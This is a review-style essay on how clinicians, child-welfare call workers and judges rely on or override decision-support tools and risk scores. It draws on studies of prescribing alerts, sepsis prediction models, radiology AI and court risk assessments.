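The tasks also differed in how easily a member could show that an answer was right. A student who solves a logic puzzle can explain the solution, and quiz players often recognise a correct answer when they hear it, so one person who is right can win over the rest of the group. Nobody in Chiang's chatrooms could prove that a defendant would reoffend. When argument can't settle a question, people need another way to end the discussion, and they can follow the machine's advice without favouring any member. The pilot-selection task falls in between, because a team could demonstrate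 the best choice by counting good and bad points, but only after its members had pooled all their facts. Many real decisions, such as whether to admit a patient or approve a loan, are closer to predicting reoffending than to solving a puzzle.

Diversity seems to affect how much groups rely on a tool more than how well they choose when to rely on it, since different views help only if the group can work out which is right. Chiang's 13 diverse groups followed COMPAS less but were no more accurate. Zercher's teams had information as diverse as the researchers could make it, but they did little better than chance without a fully informed AI.

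Small samples alone could explain some of the disagreement. Natali and colleagues report six groups, but their error counts imply seven, of which three saw the AI's answer first and four talked first. Accuracy differed by 4 percentage points between the two orders, which is about half the standard error of that difference even if every puzzle counts as a separate test. Chiang's experiment was much larger, but its results are compatible with groups being anywhere from about 4 points less accurate than individuals to 9 points more accurate. The evidence that those groups relied on the AI more than individuals did is considerably stronger than the evidence that this did not affect their accuracy.

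## Records of use: alerts, risk scores and what staff did with them

The group experiments involved a few hundred people at most, usually with little at stake. Hospitals, child-protection agencies and courts keep records of many thousands of real decisions, made by staff who also had colleagues, superiors and other work to deal with. These records typically show what the tool displayed and what the person did next, but rarely what the person would have done without the tool. Experimenters can find that out by asking people for an answer before showing them the tool's output.

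### Prescribing alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software compares it with the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function, and shows an alert if it finds a possible danger. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a menu. The log stores both the alert and the response, so a hospital can calculate its override rate:

override rate = alerts overridden ÷ alerts shown

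O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined studies of drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides judged inappropriate varied much more, from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies assessed what happened to patients.

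Pharmacists or doctors usually judge whether an override was appropriate by rereading the patient's chart and comparing the decision with guidelines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of all kinds of prescribing alerts, in which reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The table shows results from one of these, Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient prescribing between 2009 and 2011. The last column is calculated from the other two.

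| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Share of all alerts overridden inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Interacting drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts equally often. Almost all of the allergy overrides were sound, while most of the kidney overrides were mistakes. The override rates alone would have given a hospital no reason to treat the two kinds of alert differently.

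Judgements about whether an override was appropriate are also uncertain. Another study in the same review, by Slight and colleagues, covered interaction alerts from the same three years. Prescribers again overrode more than half of the alerts, but reviewers judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the other study. Reviewers within each study generally agreed closely, so the gap probably reflects different criteria or different samples of alerts rather than careless reading.

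A doctor can override an alert and still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined a year of records from a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where physicians overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reason they gave was "Will monitor as recommended" (33%), followed by "Will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). If those physicians did what they said, they kept the prescription but followed the advice in about 60% of the overrides. They may instead have clicked the first plausible reason to close the window, which would leave the same record in the alert log.

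### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is *alert fatigue*, in which staff receive so many alerts, or so many irrelevant ones, that they stop paying proper attention to any of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians miss true alerts too.

Researchers seldom measure alert fatigue directly. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a method for measuring it. That review used the number of alerts as a substitute, which assumes that many alerts cause fatigue. Only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose identifying fatigue by a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline,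 after allowing for other causes.

If fatigue causes overrides, staff should override all kinds of alert at similar rates. In Nanji's data, the rates varied widely between kinds. Interaction alerts had more inappropriate overrides than most, but not the highest override rate. Prescribers may therefore have underestimated the danger of interactions in particular. If so, showing how severe each interaction is would help more than cutting the number of alerts. But the rates for allergy, age and kidney alerts were nearly identical, as expected if fatigue were the cause.

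*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes a log of alerts warning that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians overrode 40% of the alerts in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024, so there is little sign of growing alert fatigue. Override rates differed far more between specialties than between years, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

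The patient's history may explain much of that difference. Clinicians overrode 845 of the 1,412 alerts (60%) for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only 37 of the other 949 (4%). A doctor whose patient has already taken the drug without trouble has evidence the alert leaves out, though past tolerance does not rule out later harm. The overrides look more like judgements about particular patients than indifference to alerts.

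Some alerts are broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital, which also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Outpatient clinicians had no sensible option but to dismiss it, and each dismissal raised the override rate.

### When dismissing most alerts is correct

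Even a tool that works as designed can produce mostly false alerts if the condition it detects is rare. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 patients, 2% of whom have a dangerous condition. It flags 80% of the patients who have the condition (its *sensitivity*) and raises no alert for 90% of those who don't (its *specificity*).

The tool flags 160 of the 200 patients with the condition (80%). It also flags 980 of the 9,800 patients without it (10%). The positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are true, is therefore

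160 ÷ (160 + 980) = 14%

A doctor who could perfectly tell true alerts from false ones would act on 160 and override the other 980, an override rate of 86%. Other doctors could have the same override rate and do much worse:

| How the doctor picks 160 alerts to act on | Override rate | True alerts acted on | Overrides that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 86% | 160 | 100% |
| At random | 86% | about 22 | 86% |
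| As badly as possible | 86% | 0 | 84% |

As the last column shows, hospitals can't rely on the share of correct overrides either. Because most alerts are false, most overrides are correct even if the doctor chooses them at random. Under-reliance, the share of true alerts that the doctor overrides, separates the three doctors much better. It is 0% for the perfect doctor, 86% for the random one and 100% for the worst.

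The doctor may also be right to act on alerts that are probably false. A flagged patient is seven times as likely as the average patient to have the condition. Acting on every alert means responding to about six false alarms for each real case. That may be worthwhile if the response is a cheap blood test, but not if it is a risky drug.

The predictive value also depends on how common the condition is where the hospital uses the tool. If 10% of patients had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 800 true alerts and 900 false ones, so 47% of alerts would be true. Staff on wards with different rates of the condition could therefore be right to treat the same software very differently.

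### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had published much about its accuracy.

In 2021, researchers led by Andrew Wong published an external validation of the sepsis model, a test by people other than the developer. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises the results. Sensitivity was 33%, so two-thirds of the patients with sepsis received no useful alert. Positive predictive value was 12%, so about seven of every eight alerts were false. The *area under the curve* (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen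 patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

The researchers and Epic disagreed partly because they defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong. He objects, however, that the company identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

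A later study of nine hospitals found that the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and patients were sicker, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. The arithmetic above holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, so it can make alerts in such hospitals look more trustworthy than they are.

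Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on signs of infection and failing organs. Hospitals can also adjust it to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

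Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
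|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The second version beat the first at every site. At the same sensitivity, its predictive value was between 13% and 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. Even so, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged were false alarms, depending on the site. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but only the third-highest predictive value, because sepsis was rarest there.

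The last two columns differ so much because the model rescores each patient every 15 minutes. A patient who develops sepsis on the fourth day counts as one correctly flagged patient, but may have set off many false alerts on the first day. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two ways of counting on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Counted by patient, the model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a predictive value of 14.5%, close to the invented example. Counted by individual prediction, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences, only about 4% of alerts were true, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

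Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alert earlier, and the mute then hides the later, correct one. The hospitals in this study used the general version of Epic's model, so local adjustment might have improved the results. Wong and colleagues found that muting greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were false.

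An alert can be true and still give staff no new information. To check for this, Wong and colleagues moved the deadline for predictions back to the clinician's first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, since any of these suggests that the clinician already suspected sepsis. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among correctly flagged patients, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site. The new version's alerts can therefore often give staff new information, provided that staff can tell the true alerts from the false ones.

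Staff behaviour affects these accuracy figures. Wong's definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. A doctor who believes an alert and orders both may help to make the alert count as correct. If a doctor wrongly dismisses an alert and nobody treats the patient, the case does not count as sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the first problem because the model's scores were hidden from staff.

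### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Researchers studying hospital alerts have to reconstruct which ones were wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced wrong risk scores, but researchers could recalculate the correct ones later. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to see whether staff followed the wrong scores.

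The county runs a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, meaning that a social worker will investigate. Since August 2016, they have also seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the family's records in public systems such as child welfare and criminal justice. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home reaches 18, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the call worker can still decline to screen it in if a supervisor approves.

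For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software calculated some scores from incomplete histories. Most scores that workers saw were still correct or nearly correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, leaving out cases that the law required the county to investigate.

Call workers investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those whose correct score would not have produced that label. They were even better at overriding scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. After visiting the investigated families in that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and for 15%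 of the others. The call workers had therefore identified families who needed help but whose scores were too low.

This is some of the most encouraging evidence that staff can tell good advice from bad at work, but it doesn't show that they noticed the fault. Workers heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they may have formed their own view and given the score limited weight. The physicians in Vinas's experiments had no such evidence of their own.

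The fault also affected workers' decisions to some extent. Except at the top of the scale, they were not clearly less likely to investigate when a score was too high. They also investigated most of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, though nobody knows how many they would have investigated without the label. Scores and labels count as wrong here if they differ from what the model should have displayed. Even the correct score could be an inaccurate estimate of a child's risk.

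De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience helped, because these workers had learned to screen calls before the score existed. People hired afterwards might depend on it more. The software also did not explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the zeros, or it might have persuaded workers that they did not need to check the records themselves.

### Judges and risk scores

American courts use similar scores, including COMPAS, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Supporters hoped the scores would keep low-risk people out of jail, but judges in most places are free to ignore them (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*).

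In 2011, Kentucky made a risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, by Megan Stevenson, examines more than a million criminal cases there. Judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and that more than half of this increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. In Stevenson's account, judges returned to their previous habits.

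The drift may have causes other than habit. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also increased, so some judges may have lost confidence after seeing releases go wrong. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* attributes the drift to political pressure on judges who must win or keep their posts. Court records show the drift but can't distinguish between these explanations.

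Virginia introduced risk scores into sentencing in the early 2000s. One score identified low-risk nonviolent offenders whom judges could divert from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion and appeared to use the scores less over time.

Risk scores did influence sentences. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cutoff for a diversion recommendation with those just above it. The two groups were almost alike, so any sudden difference in sentencing should come from the recommendation. Those who received it were 6 percentage points less likely to be jailed, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but overall imprisonment did not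 change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Many of the judges' departures from the risk scores favored young defendants. Young people have high scores because age strongly predicts crime, but courts traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and simulations suggest that full compliance would have raised it by 15. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may agree with the prediction and still think prison undeserved. In the 2024 published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac describe such systematic departures as a sign that judges were pursuing other objectives. Counting them all as under-reliance would mean assuming that preventing crime is a judge's only aim.

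Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. In the Virginia courts that responded most to the scores, racial disparities grew, partly because judges treated white defendants more leniently than black defendants with the same score. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a similar result from Kentucky, where judges overrode low- and moderate-risk ratings more often for black defendants.

Virginia officials designed a second score, for sex offenders, so that it could only justify longer sentences for high-risk offenders, but sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac conjecture that low scores gave judges political cover, because a lenient judge could point to the score as a second opinion. Judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have. If the conjecture is right, the score changed sentences by reducing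 the blame judges expected for leniency.

Albright found evidence in Kentucky bail decisions that judges respond to the recommendation attached to a risk score as well as to the score itself. Between 2011 and 2013, the recommendations changed while the predictions shown to judges stayed the same, and the judges' decisions changed too. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants' risk, so the recommendations themselves must have mattered. A recommendation may have protected judges from criticism or given busy judges an easy default.

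### What agreement in a record means

As in the laboratory, staff who agree with a tool may be deferring to it or may have reached the same decision independently. The Allegheny data allow a rough estimate of how often each happens. Before the tool existed, workers investigated 58% of the cases that it would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71%. If the earlier rate would otherwise have continued, the tool changed workers' decisions in about 13% of these cases, and about four-fifths of the apparent agreement (58 ÷ 71) was independent of it. An auditor who saw only the later records might have concluded that workers deferred to the tool in all 71%.

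Records can also hide a tool's influence. Suppose a judge plans a three-year sentence, sees a low risk score with a recommendation against prison, and settles on one year. The court file records a departure from the recommendation, although the judge took two years off the sentence because of the score. Similarly, if a nurse saw a sepsis warning and phoned a doctor, who examined the patient and ordered antibiotics without opening the alert, the log would show that nobody had acted on it.

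The reasons for a decision are the weakest part of most records. A menu entry such as "will monitor" doesn't show whether the doctor knew better than the alert, was in a hurry or feared the consequences of changing a colleague's prescription. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a participant describes dismissing a prompt about a patient's resuscitation status because they had opened the chart for something else. Court files are just as uninformative about whether judges worry about their own standing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that a score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can undermine the legitimacy of the judge who relies on it, but a judge with that worry could leave the same record as one who never looked at the score.

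## Observation and interviews at work

Researchers have to watch people at work and ask them questions to find out what records leave out, such as whether people thought about a tool's advice, whom they had to persuade and whether the rules let them act on it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe ten months of such fieldwork at an American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. From January 2019 they spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists in three departments. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews.

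Radiologists in three departments studied a patient's images and reached a judgement before looking at an AI tool's result. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly changed their conclusions because of the AI, although a log would have shown all three departments using their tools.

### Disagreement without reasons

In most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, the AI disagreed with the radiologist, and none of the three tools gave reasons.

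| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images available | Detailed CT scans, viewable slice by slice | Mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | One x-ray of the hand |
| What the AI showed | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes marking suspected cancers | An age in years and months |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Examined the marked spot closely and often revised the diagnosis | Glanced at the spot and dismissed it | Looked at the same x-ray again and kept the first answer |

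A chest CT scan can show hundreds of small white circles that are normal tissue, and radiologists worried about missing an abnormal one among them. When the AI marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and checked older scans. When it marked three spots that one radiologist had not expected, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another put a case aside when the AI's results failed to load, phoned a technician, and only reluctantly finished without them.

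The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day, at under three minutes per case. Their AI marked many harmless specks of calcium, and one radiologist said, "I blow so many things off." The AI's marks could add suspicions, but when it left a worrying area unmarked, the radiologists did not feel able to cancel a biopsy on that basis.

The third group compared a child's x-ray with textbook pictures at one-year intervals to judge whether the skeleton was maturing normally. Their AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", and they had no idea how it could be so precise. One radiologist put a child between 8 and 9 when the AI's estimate was close to 10. She looked at the x-ray and the textbook again, learned nothing new and kept her answer. In published tests, the AI had matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases, so many of the disagreements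 at Urbanside may have been over age differences too small to change the verdict.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the lung radiologists investigated: how far the AI reduced their uncertainty, how much time pressure they faced, and whether their images contained enough information to check its results. The lung radiologists were also under strong pressure to work quickly, but they thought the AI's results were worth the extra time. In the breast department the pressure was extreme. Lack of time alone doesn't explain the difference, because the bone-age radiologists did look again and it didn't help them. Seniority and general attitudes to AI do not seem to explain it either. The departments differed in several respects and used different AIs, so the comparison can't show which factor mattered most.

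The kind of doubt the radiologists had may also have mattered. The lung radiologists were most unsure whether they had found every nodule, and a bare circle helps with that. The breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality they had already seen was malignant, and an unexplained mark adds little to that decision.

*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that clinicians need to understand how an AI reached its recommendation in order to decide whether to keep or change their own judgement. At Urbanside, two radiologists debated whether the bone-age AI was relying on the wrist bones, which they considered a poor guide. Software could have highlighted the areas behind each estimate, but the hospital had not installed it. Highlighting might have settled their argument without making their diagnoses more accurate, since the physicians using CORA gave up correct answers more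 often when a citation seemed to support the wrong one.

It is also unclear whether the breast radiologists were wrong to dismiss the AI. They and the researchers rarely learned what happened to patients in the long run. In one case, a radiologist had called a woman back for more images because of an area that the AI had not marked. A week later, a colleague examined the new images and judged the area benign. Following the AI might have spared the patient a visit, but nobody could confirm that without knowing her later health. The study therefore shows how radiologists dealt with disagreement but can't establish how often they relied too little on the AI.

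Another proposal is to avoid the disagreement altogether. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) reports an editorial in which the physician-scientist Eric Topol and the AI expert Pranav Rajpurkar call for clearly separating radiologists' work from AI's. Rajpurkar describes the current situation as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

### Nurses between the model and the doctor

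The Urbanside radiologists could decide for themselves what to do with the AI's results, but at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, the person who saw the AI's advice had to convince someone more senior.

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that Duke's earlier automatic sepsis alert system produced over 100 pop-ups a day for certain high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. For its replacement, Sepsis Watch, the hospital put rapid response nurses between the software and the emergency doctors. The nurses watched an iPad that showed every emergency patient's risk, which a deep-learning model recalculated each hour. When a patient reached high risk or met the criteria for sepsis, a nurse phoned the senior doctor in charge of that patient.

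The nurse was not allowed to diagnose or treat sepsis, and the doctor did not see the app. A patient's card stayed on the nurse's list until the nurse and doctor had spoken. At the model's high-risk threshold, only about one warning in five was correct, so nurses often phoned busy doctors about patients who did not need treatment for sepsis.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. The nurses worked elsewhere in the hospital and were strangers to many of the doctors. "They don't know who we are, they don't really know what we do," one said. To make their calls welcome, the nurses grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call, avoided shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk. Some mentioned tests the doctor had already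 ordered, to show that they knew the case.

One nurse said they would not argue with a doctor who was not worried about sepsis, because the doctor had seen the patient and the nurse had only seen a screen. That is a sensible division of labour, but it means that a tactful nurse offered little protection if the doctor wrongly dismissed a warning.

Doctors also asked why the model had flagged a patient. The nurse Dina Sarro recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she "wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm". Nurses began routinely reading the patient's records before phoning, which the designers had not planned. This gave them clinical facts to discuss, though not necessarily the facts behind the score. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's output can go unexplained, but someone still has to justify the clinical decision. At Urbanside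 the radiologists had to do this themselves, and two of the three groups did not find it worthwhile or possible.

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call the nurses' efforts "repair work". Sepsis Watch had disrupted the usual relations between doctors and nurses, and the nurses had to make the new arrangement work by choosing their words carefully and managing other people's irritation. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue this labour. A project budget may cover building the model and buying the tablets, but not the time nurses spend preparing for each call.

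Those minutes could also reduce the benefit of an early warning. Some nurses waited for more test results before they felt confident enough to phone, and one said that reaching a busy doctor could take another hour or two. Sendak and colleagues put the average time from admission to sepsis at about two hours. Much of that time can therefore pass before a doctor hears about a warning issued soon after admission.

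One doctor complained of getting a Sepsis Watch call an hour after every order for blood cultures, which test for infection. The call interrupted other work to report a suspicion that the doctor already had. Other doctors found a phone call less tiring than a pop-up and harder to ignore. After the interviews, the hospital stopped requiring calls about patients for whom doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

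Doctors who distrusted a warning reported that they still watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. The app would have recorded only that the doctor had decided against treatment. Sendak and colleagues also think staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted with experience. They do not report how many decisions changed, so this is weak evidence of over-reliance.

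The tool affected doctors' and nurses' standing differently. One emergency doctor described a common feeling that a machine can't replace a physician's training or presence at the bedside. Several nurses took pride in a new role that used their clinical judgement. A tool that threatens a senior expert's authority can raise the standing of someone lower in the hierarchy, which may be why the nurses spoke more warmly of its accuracy than the doctors did. The nurses were also better informed, because the project team gave them data on the tool's success.

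### Advice that staff could not act on

Nurses in Thailand hoped for a similar rise in standing. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied a Google AI that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Several nurses said that doctors dismissed their readings of eye photographs ("They don't believe us," one explained), and they hoped the AI would prove them right.

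Thailand had a strong reason to try the AI. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the country had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and results could take up to ten weeks. The AI could identify signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

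In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede, a researcher at Google, describes watching and interviewing nurses at 11 clinics over eight months. The developers had trained the AI on high-quality images and set it to reject poor ones. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the AI rejected more than a fifth of their images. Slow internet connections delayed the rest. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

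Rejecting blurred images protects the AI's accuracy but can mean extra travel for patients and extra work for nurses. Under the study's original rules, a patient with an unreadable image had to see a specialist, often at another clinic on another day. Some patients had no car or could not easily take time off work. The rules required the referral even when a nurse believed that the eye was healthy and the trip probably unnecessary. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs in the hope that the AI would accept them. The AI's accuracy in the laboratory did not show how many patients would have to travel.

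Google's researchers then changed the rule so that eye specialists reviewed such images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether to refer the patient. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. The change addressed the complaint without requiring a more accurate model.

Beede and her colleagues were studying their own employer's product, so their enthusiasm about one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients and was "unstoppable" with the tool, calls for some caution. Their account of rejected images and queues is easier to believe because it reflected badly on the product.

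A more recent Dutch case shows that staff can also leave accurate advice unused because no action is tied to it. In 2026, Raven, de Hond and colleagues reported on a tool that predicted which emergency patients at Leiden University Medical Center would need a hospital bed. Its predictions appeared on a dashboard soon after the patient arrived and updated every five minutes as new data came in. The model remained accurate throughout the four-month study.

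The project followed much of the usual advice on winning over staff. Doctors, nurses and specialists helped shape the dashboard in three focus groups, another 22 people advised on training, and the team gave presentations and hands-on support. Of the 25 staff who answered a survey after four months, about half said they rarely used the dashboard and 17% said they never did.

Staff had to open the dashboard separately from the patient records at the start of each shift, and this familiar extra step was one obstacle to using it. They could also do little with its predictions because of how the hospital divided authority. Nurses could see that a patient would probably need a bed, but they couldn't admit anyone. Doctors could, but they often waited for test results, a specialist's agreement or a supervisor's opinion, whatever the dashboard predicted. Nobody had a mandate to coordinate beds across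 the hospital, and the receiving wards were often short of space.

A hypothetical example shows how the prediction could have helped. Suppose that at noon the dashboard gives each of ten patients a 90% chance of admission, that doctors will decide at three o'clock, and that a ward needs two hours to prepare a bed. If the wards start preparing ten beds at one o'clock, the nine patients expected to be admitted can move at three. If the wards wait for the doctors' decisions, those nine move at five. Starting early saves the patients 18 hours of waiting in total, but the wards prepare one bed unnecessarily. If the hospital lets nobody reserve a bed before the doctor decides, the patients wait until five however good the prediction is, and they may wait longer if the wards are full.

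Leiden had no rule that a high probability should trigger a provisional reservation. The clinicians themselves had preferred to avoid extra decision rules at that stage. After four months, staff were less inclined to agree that a real-time dashboard could support their daily work. Enthusiasm appeared to fall more among the nurses, who dealt most with patient flow and had the least power over it. They also worried less about AI replacing them.

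The share of patients who stayed in the department for more than four hours rose from 19.8% before the tool to 26.1% during the study. The tool probably did not cause the increase, because few people used it, the mix of patients had changed, and an analysis that adjusted for such differences found no significant association between the tool and length of stay.

### What clinicians ask for, and what they use

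The Leiden clinicians got the freedom they wanted and then made little use of the tool. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask clinicians what kind of AI they would like.

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025, most of them from intensive care and emergency departments. They also interviewed 11. Only 22 of the 57 had used AI in their clinical work. The interviewees responded to mock alerts, and some also discussed an invented patient. The results therefore describe what clinicians expect of AI more than how they behave with it.

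Three-quarters of the respondents said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on an ordinary ward, but only 44% said they would for patients in intensive care and for emergency patients whose problem was still unclear. The interviews suggest that clinicians thought sicker patients needed more human judgement. This is a problem for tools such as Sepsis Watch, which are meant to find patients who are about to become very ill.

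The help clinicians wanted from AI also seemed to depend on how the researchers asked. When respondents picked from a list of possible uses, 41 of the 57 chose help with selecting antibiotics, the task Stanford had built MYCIN for half a century earlier. But when five doctors and other prescribers worked through a case of septic shock, they were sceptical about AI help with the first antibiotics and fluids, which follow standard protocols. They were more receptive to help with harder questions, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few to outweigh a survey of 57, but their answers fit the behaviour of the lung radiologists, who valued the AI where they felt least sure.

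Ten of the 11 interviewees preferred an alert that let them opt in to its recommendation over one that made them opt out. Eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI, and one doctor said that people were "getting burnt out by the term". Each pair of alerts differed in several ways, so these preferences can't be attributed to any single feature. The experience at Leiden suggests that clinicians can like an optional tool and still not use it, but the comparison is loose because an alert reaches people while they are working and the Leiden dashboard did not.

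All 57 Emory respondents rated transparency as important or very important. The physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey had ranked explanations first. At Leiden, after trying the tool, staff considered it less important to know which factors drove the predictions. Perhaps people want explanations most when they have no experience to go on. Or perhaps Leiden's staff cared less about why the model predicted an admission once they found they could do nothing about it.

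### Can people explain their own behaviour?

Interviewees may not know why they followed or ignored a tool, and they may give a respectable reason instead of an embarrassing one. A breast radiologist who says the AI adds nothing might be right, or might be defending a habit formed under time pressure. Watching people work helps a little. The Urbanside radiologists were teaching, so they often reasoned aloud as they worked, and the researchers heard their thinking before asking anyone to justify it. But having trainees present may have led them to sound more careful than usual.

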